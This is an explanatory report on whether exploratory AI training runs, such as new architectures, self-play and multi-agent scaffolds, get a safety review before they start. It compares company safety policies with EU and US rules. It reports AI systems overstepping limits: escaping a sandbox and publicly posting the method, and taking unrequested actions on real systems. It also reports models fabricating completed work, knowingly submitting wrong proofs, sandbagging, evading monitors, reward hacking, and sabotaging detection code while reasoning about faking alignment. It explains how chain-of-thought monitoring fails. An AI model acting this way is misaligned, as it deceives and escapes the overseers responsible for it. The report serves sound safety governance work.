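# Deciding when an exploratory AI training run needs a safety review before it starts

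## What an exploratory training run is and what can go wrong before release

An exploratory training run is an AI experiment whose method is new enough that past runs are a weak guide to its result. It may train a new model or use an existing one in an untried way. AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run many of these experiments. A prior review examines what such an experiment might produce and which precautions it needs before it starts.

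Much safety testing happens shortly before the public gets access to a finished model. The essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the independent AI testing group METR, compares this practice to crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Testing just before release suits products whose main danger is to the customer. But a powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, while it is still inside the company.

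### From data to release

A model of this kind is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages that overlap in practice.

Pretraining begins once staff have gathered and cleaned the data. The model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. For a language model, this means predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not yet work well as an assistant.

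Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises the attempt, and the weights change to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. When the tasks involve operating a computer, the model practises on one, so reinforcement learning is often the first time its outputs trigger actions.

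Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which staff can test before training continues. Developers also build a scaffold around the model, software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A model that pursues a goal through a scaffold with little supervision is called an agent. The company's own staff then start using the model, which is called internal deployment. The company may release the model to customers or the public weeks or months later, or never.

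Before 2025, models improved largely because developers made them bigger and pretrained them on more data. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. An experiment can therefore improve a model substantially without being a giant pretraining run.

### Routine runs and exploratory ones

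A routine run uses the same design and the same sort of data as a series of earlier models, but more computation, so its builders can extrapolate from those models. They can also check whether their expectations are consistent with one another. Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that computation, dataset size and training time should be in some proportion to one another, given the scaling laws that relate such inputs to performance. If the predicted ability does not fit the other figures, someone should ask why.

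An exploratory run lacks that series of precedents. Most leading models are transformers, which use an "attention" mechanism to pick out the relevant parts of the input. If a team tries a new architecture, for example by replacing attention with a memory that the model rewrites as it processes the input, and trains it from scratch, the scaling curves for transformers may or may not apply.

In a self-play run, a model learns from tasks or opponents that it or its copies generate. One copy might write programming puzzles while another solves them, with both training on the results and the puzzles getting harder throughout the run. A scaffold experiment may involve no training. For example, a researcher might give thirty copies of an existing model a shared notebook, a budget of computer time and a week to improve a piece of software, then watch what they do together.

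Routine and exploratory runs differ by degree. Belfield notes that ordinary large runs also produce surprises and that perfect prediction is not possible. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is hard to classify. Its *System Card* (2026) reports gains above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but describes the training too generally for an outsider to tell how new the method was.

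### Four points at which to review

A laboratory can stop and examine an experiment at four points. A reviewer has more evidence at each later point but can prevent fewer problems.

| Point of review | What reviewers have to go on | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The proposal and the results of earlier runs | Any harm from the experiment, including the creation of the weights |
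| At a checkpoint | A partly trained model and the record of its behaviour so far | Harm from further training, and from tools or network access that the model would otherwise keep |
| Before internal use | A working model and a short period of tests | Damage to company systems, misuse by staff, and flawed or sabotaged work on later models |
| Before release | All earlier tests, plus experience from internal use | Misuse and accidents among outside users |

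METR argues for moving attention towards the top of that table because some dangers are harder for a company to undo than others. A company can end the danger from customers by taking a model off the market, and the danger from internal use by stopping that use. But stopping a training run leaves the existing weights, which somebody can still steal unless security is strong. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms and wants to keep it. It also asks laboratories to forecast a model's abilities before training and, at the very least, to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use.

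Intermediate reviews can miss problems, as they did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran regular automated audits of the model's behaviour during training, but the audits did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and the trouble later appeared in those sessions. Early signs of very strong general ability then led the company to add a new step. It kept the model out of its internal coding agents for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. One assessment replayed a week of real requests from staff.

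The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leadership lifted the block. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic's explanations are that the worst behaviours were too rare to catch without many test sessions, that a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real use, and that the short testing period led them to focus on blatant failures. The company still considers the step worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

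The review before release had a larger effect. Tests had shown that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and gave selected partners access only for defensive security work.

A scaffold experiment can go through without most of these reviews. It changes no weights, so it produces no checkpoints. If the model is already in internal use or on sale, the company has already held the later reviews, but on the model without the new scaffold. For an experiment like the thirty copies with a notebook, the review before launch may be the only one.

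### What can happen before release

Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap of at least six weeks. The weights already existed before February 24. During internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model.

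The time between a model's first internal use and its release varies a good deal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could document only the three weeks of outside testing, so the internal period may have been longer.

Outsiders see very little of what happens in the weeks before release. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix problems in released systems, and that internal use faces no such pressure. This period also matters more as models improve, because the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

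The most direct danger is that a model acts on real systems during training or testing. Reinforcement learning for agents routinely gives a model a command line and access to outside networks. According to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Alibaba's ROME agent took unrequested actions on real systems during such training, and these were discovered only through firewall alerts. The paper also calls behaviour at this stage largely unmonitored, which is probably too sweeping, because Anthropic automatically screens a significant fraction of its training transcripts.

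Tests carry a similar risk. In one, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure but public websites. It showed no ability to reach its own weights.

Anthropic is fairly confident that in this and similar incidents the model was trying to finish an assigned task by unwanted means and had no separate hidden goal. That is only partly reassuring, because a capable model with a badly specified task and a network connection can cause this sort of harm without one. Further cases followed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models took unauthorised actions during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

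METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models at the time. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. The companies could redact their own information and could have left the exercise silently, so the finding depends in part on what they chose to share.

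Theft is a separate danger because it does not depend on how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can train away the safety measures and run the model beyond the developer's control. Some versions made during development never had safeguards, such as the "helpful only" versions Anthropic keeps for testing. Delaney and colleagues think an outside hacker would probably find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. They worry more about employees and contractors who already have access and might take the weights or misuse the model without removing it.

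The remaining danger comes from the laboratory's own reliance on the model. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), companies now use internal models for AI research, engineering, evaluations, safety research and producing training data. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview gave its staff an average fourfold productivity gain, but judged that the model fell short of compressing two years of research progress into one.

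A model with hidden aims could use such a position to poison its successor's training data or corrupt the tests the successor must pass. Delaney and colleagues warn that the damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. This risk is still hypothetical, and Anthropic found no sign of such aims in Mythos Preview. There is already some evidence of a more ordinary failure. In the 24-hour review, the early version tended to make up steps it had not completed, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs in difficult mathematics. Its competence made these faults harder to spot. If staff rely on work like that to decide whether the next model is safe, the errors enter that model's safety record without anyone intending it.

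### Choosing before the evidence exists

Only a review held before the run starts comes before all of these dangers, but at that point there is no new model to test. Reviewers must rely on the plan, some earlier results and their own judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: if they act early, they risk useless or harmful measures, and if they wait for proof, they leave society exposed. Research managers face a smaller version of this dilemma every week when they consider proposals.

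Reviewing every experiment would take too much time. If a laboratory started fifty experiments a week and gave each one a day of the kind of testing that Mythos Preview received, it would need ten teams working five days a week on nothing else, and a day was not enough to catch Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. Reading a plan takes less effort than testing a model, but requiring approval for every small trial would still badly slow the trial and error on which the research depends.

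Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and it has to rely on what the people proposing an experiment can say in advance. Belfield argues that a company planning a large run will already have the planned dates, the amount of computation, a description of the data and a forecast of the model's abilities, because such an expensive project requires that planning anyway. A small exploratory trial may come with only a page of notes, and the forecast of abilities is the part its designers are least able to supply.

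## What company policies and laws require before a run starts

Most current rules call for a safety review before a company releases a model, and some call for one before its staff use the model widely. Few call for one before a team starts an experiment. The main exceptions either apply only when a run is forecast to produce something dangerous or cover only advanced reinforcement learning.

Companies publish their own rules in frontier safety policies, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published such a policy. This section mostly covers three of these policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier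 Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026). All three use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger precautions.

Companies can sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's final text dates from July 2025. In the United States, California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

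| Rules | What sets off a review | What the review must precede | Who decides | Can the decision stop a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A date every three to six months; a significantly more capable public model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Nothing, for internal models; for public models, the analysis accompanies release | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, but the policy compels a delay only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
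| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, or a forecast of severe risk during development | Deployment, including that of major internal agents; at the "Critical" level, further development | The CEO or a delegate, with advice from an internal safety group | Yes, at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with materially greater abilities | First release; high-risk internal use of some models | A "governance function" that the framework does not name | Only through a condition on security |
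| EU Code of Practice | Trigger points that the company chooses; a plan to put the model on the market | Placing the model on the EU market | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Release or extensive internal use, under the company's own framework | Release, for the public report | The company | The laws give no one the power to stop a run |

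### What sets off a review

Anthropic reviews its models mainly on a schedule. Its policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that explains what its models can do, what precautions it takes and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Each report covers every model the public can use. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, through sabotage or automated research and development. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

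If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it must publish an analysis of the model within 30 days. The policy sets no deadline for the determination itself, so a model could finish training and be used inside the company for weeks before the 30 days begin. Earlier versions of the policy also required a new assessment after training computation grew by a certain amount, but the current version does not.

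OpenAI bases its framework on what a model might be able to do. It tracks three areas of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. The framework covers a new or changed deployment if it could plausibly reach a threshold, unless OpenAI has already documented safeguards for that risk. It can also cover an agent that only staff will use, if the agent substantially advances what AI can do.

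OpenAI can also apply the framework to a model during development. If its forecasts and threat analysis suggest a severe risk before release, it selects a checkpoint to review. This review happens after training has begun, but a forecast can at least trigger it.

The assessment Google DeepMind requires depends largely on whether a model counts as new. The company treats checkpoints and versions as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A new model gets a full assessment, including tests with suitable scaffolds. A later version first gets a lighter check, typically after a post-training run has finished, based on facts such as its size and its scores on general benchmarks. It gets the full assessment only if it has materially greater abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. An unusual reinforcement learning experiment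 on an existing base model would therefore normally get its first check after the experiment ended.

Google DeepMind tries to cover the time between assessments with a safety buffer. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its most serious capability thresholds, so that a warning comes before a later version reaches them. This works if capabilities grow in roughly predictable steps, but an exploratory run might produce a larger jump.

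The EU Code lets each company choose the trigger points at which it must run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations. A company can define them by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, the computation a model uses to answer, or the model's tools and permissions. The company must describe and justify its choices in a safety framework. It could make the launch of any run with a new method a trigger point, but the Code does not require this.

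The amount of harm that reviewers look for also varies, even within one company. OpenAI designed its Preparedness Framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and Europe, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A reviewer who considered only the larger harms could approve an experiment that should worry a reviewer using the lower threshold. But the second framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around the company's oversight.

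### What the review must come before

These rules cover release better than any other step. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside Google, although it can skip this for a small, low-risk release to trusted testers. OpenAI tests every model under its framework before deployment. The EU Code requires a full risk assessment at least before a company places the model on the European market, and SB 53 requires a public report by the time of release.

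The rules for internal use have more gaps. Google DeepMind requires approval before "high-risk" internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's security infrastructure. This applies only to models that have reached its thresholds for AI research, or for stealth and situational awareness, meaning they can get around basic oversight and use details of their own surroundings. Reaching the threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks doesn't trigger additional deployment safeguards for internal use, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its staff. Those controls are aimed at people, so if a model started hacking other systems without instructions, the framework would have to cover this through the stealth threshold.

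OpenAI covers that case more directly. Once a model reaches the High level for cyberattacks, the company requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. At the same level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires only stronger security, even though a model that speeds up research does so mostly inside the company.

Anthropic does not have to complete a Risk Report before it starts using a model internally. In its next report, it must discuss any decision it has made since the previous report to deploy a high-risk model internally, and whether that decision still looks reasonable given new information. Managers may decide more carefully if they know they will have to defend the decision in public, but the model will already have been in use for some time when the report comes out.

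SB 53 follows a similar pattern. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a company counts as a developer once it starts training such a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the main duties. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. None of these duties requires anyone to examine a run before it begins.

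The law also covers some incidents during development. A company must report when a model deceives it to get round its controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report, and New York allows 72 hours.

Under the first draft of the EU Code, companies would have given notice two weeks before training, but the final text omits this step. The AI Act itself still requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, or after the company learns that it will. Companies book computation in advance, so this notice can be due close to the start of a large run, but it does not lead to a review of the training plan. Under the Code, the company must then settle its safety framework within four weeks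 of the notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. The Code obliges a company that intends to sell a model in Europe to assess risks throughout the model's life, including during training, but it requires little for experiments run without that intention.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced the requirement that applies closest to the start of a run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to a test that led to an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company now requires automatic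 monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitor examines the model's internal activity as it processes each piece of text, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computation.

A team must now have that monitoring in place to run such training. The monitoring catches problems during the run, but it does not involve anyone examining the plan. On September 28, OpenAI proposed something closer to a prior review. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

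OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. The proposal refers to "continuing" a run, so it is unclear whether the documents must exist before training starts. The proposal would not cover pretraining a new architecture or a scaffold experiment that involves no training.

### Who decides

The final decision nearly always belongs to the head of the company. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and what the company may do next. The officer also approves "relevant" decisions about developing models, but the policy does not define that term.

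The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards and do not routinely vote on training runs. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' AI already creating similar risks, an argument that competition makes tempting.

Anthropic must also get an outside review of a report if the report covers models that have reached its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the full report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company can therefore act before their comments arrive. Anthropic is working towards having the outside review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

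At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The CEO or a delegate makes the decision and can act without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by stalling. A board committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders cannot tell how senior the decision-makers are or whether they are independent of the team that built the model.

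These arrangements suit a handful of large decisions each year, but they are little help to a researcher who wants to know who can approve a small, unusual experiment. OpenAI comes closest to an answer, because its advisory group decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case. Someone must first notice the case and raise it.

No government body approves a run under the EU Code, California's SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Office receives companies' frameworks and reports. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, and California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised a review before every unusual run, the state could enforce that promise.

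A company's best-known safety policy may not be the framework it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and meets its duties under SB 53 through a separate document. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet those duties, and OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A strong promise in the better-known policy may therefore carry less legal weight than a modest one in the compliance document.

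The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September 2026, adds outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors' influence on training will depend partly on whether those standards cover plans for individual runs.

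### When a decision can stop a run

OpenAI has the clearest rule. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. For cyberattacks, a model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The framework also calls for extra safeguards while OpenAI develops any model it forecasts will reach the Critical level, so in principle a run could face conditions before it starts.

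OpenAI first applied this rule to Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model had reached that level.

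The rule for the most dangerous models was the least finished part of OpenAI's 2025 framework, and the company had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the document, it already suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has moved away from a firm rule of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of ability. The current policy requires a delay in two scenarios, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looks likely to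 accelerate further.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor introduces a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but does not necessarily commit to delaying.

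A situation between those two is more likely, where several companies are close together and none knows exactly how good the others' precautions are. The policy does not require a delay in that case. Anthropic defends this as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

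That argument has some force for a long pause by a whole company. It is much weaker for a review of one experiment, which might take a few days and would hardly change a company's competitive position. The conditions also depend on information about rivals that Anthropic acknowledges it will often lack. The policy still allows Anthropic to stop for its own reasons, as it did when it delayed its next pretraining run in November 2026.

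OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's framework explicitly exempts further development from its requirement for deployment safeguards. Once a model reaches a threshold, the framework sets only one condition for continuing development, which is that the model's weights are suitably protected. The company can meet this condition by judging its existing security adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere. The framework doesn't require the company to stop a run because the model behaves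 dangerously during training.

The EU Code has the broadest wording. Signatories may proceed with development, sale or use only if they judge the model's systemic risks acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. Read literally, these rules cover every point in a training run and any dangerous ability within the Code's scope. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own model.

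The other large developers also differ on whether their main commitments apply to development or deployment. In their 2025 policies, Meta committed to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce, and Microsoft committed to pause development if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Microsoft also looks for early signs of dangerous abilities during pretraining. Amazon's and xAI's main commitments apply to deployment. Microsoft and Amazon have signed the EU Code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

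### Three experiments under these rules

Suppose a team wants to train a small model from scratch with a new architecture. Google DeepMind would count this as a new model, which needs a full assessment if the company releases it but doesn't need one before the run. Anthropic would include it in a Risk Report if the public could use it, or if the company found its risks significantly greater than before. The American laws would not count it as a frontier model if the training used fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI's forecast rule could apply only if someone predicted a severe risk.

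Most small trials produce weak models, so not reviewing them is usually sensible. The rules fail in the rare case where a new design gets far more capability from the same computation than older designs did, because a company could then have a dangerous model that looked too small to review.

A self-play run on an existing frontier model would receive more attention, at least at OpenAI, where the team would need the new monitoring and, if the September proposal becomes a rule, safety documentation. After training, Google DeepMind would probably compare the model with the last version it assessed. Anthropic's 30-day rule would apply only if staff judged the new model significantly riskier and the company was using it internally.

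The scaffold experiment with thirty copies and a shared notebook produces no new model, but several rules could still apply. Google DeepMind would require approval beforehand if the copies were automating AI research and the model had already reached one of the relevant thresholds. Its framework has the weakest limits on training, but the strongest rule before an experiment like this one starts. OpenAI would have to decide whether the thirty copies amounted to a significant internal agent that substantially advanced what AI can do, which is hard to know before they have done anything. Anthropic would have to include the model in a Risk Report, possibly months after the experiment, if a week's work by thirty copies counted as "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

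In all three cases, whether anyone reviews a run before it starts depends heavily on what the company expects from it. Those expectations can be wrong, as they were in the Hugging Face incident. In Constantin's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that broke in because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a rule applies only to runs that look dangerous, underestimating a model creates the danger and also keeps the rule from being applied.

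The EU Code requires each signatory to estimate in writing when it will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate covers the company's models as a whole, so it cannot show whether a particular run will produce a model in the next tier. But a company that expects to reach that tier within four months has a good reason to look at every unusual run planned for those months, although the Code does not require it to use the estimate this way.

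## Which experiment designs make outcomes hard to foresee

A proposal for an exploratory run always describes a method, even though it may not include a reliable forecast. Research from 2025 and 2026 has identified several methods that tend to produce unexpected outcomes. Each also weakens a signal that reviewers normally use to spot problems, such as readable reasoning or good results in single-agent tests.

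### Architectures that reason without words

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. To solve a hard problem, it writes down intermediate results, called the chain of thought, and uses them as input for the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares these notes to the working someone jots down during a difficult maths problem.

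Developers encourage models to reason in writing because it makes them more capable, but it also lets people read part of the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this written reasoning might reveal a dangerous plan. Some tasks are too hard for a model to finish without writing its reasoning down. On easier tasks, it may still write its reasoning down out of a tendency it picked up earlier. The first reason gives more protection, since further training could remove the tendency with little loss of performance.

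OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and final answers alone. Reading the reasoning also helps explain what went wrong after an incident. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, policy director at a Washington think tank, thinks investigators had few ways other than reading the reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

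Some new architectures move part of the reasoning out of the text. A continuous-thought model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as its next input without first turning it into a word, and repeats this several times before writing an answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that these internal steps have no inherent meaning as text, so a human can't read them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two ways to train such a model. COCONUT replaces written steps with internal ones in stages, and CODI trains a model to compress its own written reasoning. Both start from readable reasoning and remove it, so a reviewer should easily recognise a proposal of this kind.

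A looped transformer is easier to miss. It runs the same layers of the network several times before producing each piece of text. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, which gives it an effective depth of 192 layers (48 × 4) with no additional weights. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A team could propose loops purely to save money and not think of the experiment as relevant to safety.

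OpenAI's Astra brought this design to public attention. In September 2026, after The Information reported that Astra used it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. According to Hashim, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further.

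In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether more loops make reasoning harder to monitor. They gave two small Ouro models questions that came with a hint, such as a user's correct guess. Another AI model read the reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on the hint. In the stress tests, the researchers told the Ouro models to keep the hint out of their reasoning.

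Their score divides the share of correct answers that the monitor flagged by the minimum share that must have depended on the hint. If a model answers correctly in 80% of attempts with the hint and 20% without it, at least three-quarters of its correct answers with the hint depend on it. If the monitor flags 30% of all the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 30 divided by 75, or 40%. The score is capped at 100%.

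In one stress test of the smaller Ouro model, doubling the loops from four to eight cut the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five question sets stayed fairly stable. The model's accuracy changed little on most tasks, so benchmark results alone would not have shown that its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

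In the same study, the falls appeared when the model had instructions to hide something, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. But the models in those comparisons also differed in their training data, and all of them were far smaller than a frontier model. Loops are a good reason to look closely at a proposal, but a looped model will not necessarily be opaque.

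OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier model Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The overview also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true, but Astra could also have received fewer flags because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

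Factors other than architecture can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing anything down, as do models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. Ordinary progress may therefore reduce readable reasoning gradually, while a new architecture could remove much of it in a single experiment.

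Reviewers do not yet have a good substitute for written reasoning. One idea is to translate the model's internal steps into text. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), monitors trained on such translations did as well as monitors of ordinary written reasoning in mathematics, but not in general question answering. Another idea is to study the network's internal workings directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this research lags behind what models can do, and lists extending it beyond transformers as an open problem. The tools may therefore be least dependable on the architectures where reviewers would need them most.

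*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Bakker and Anwar added a training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This improved monitoring in three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. The same training could repair evasive notes, but only if the model writes notes.

### A new reward in reinforcement learning

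In reinforcement learning, the scoring procedure defines success, and it may have flaws. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting those flaws. For instance, a coding model might write a program that recognises a test and prints the expected answer without solving the problem.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that reward hacking can become a safety problem as well as a quality problem. They gave a pretrained model information about possible cheats, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At around the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded.

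In one test, the model had to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. Standard safety training then improved its behaviour in ordinary conversation, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks, so a reviewer who tested it only by chatting would have passed it.

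One remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the sort of system that breaks rules. Two runs with the same tasks, scoring and computation could therefore produce very different models because of one sentence in the prompt, and few proposals would go into that much detail.

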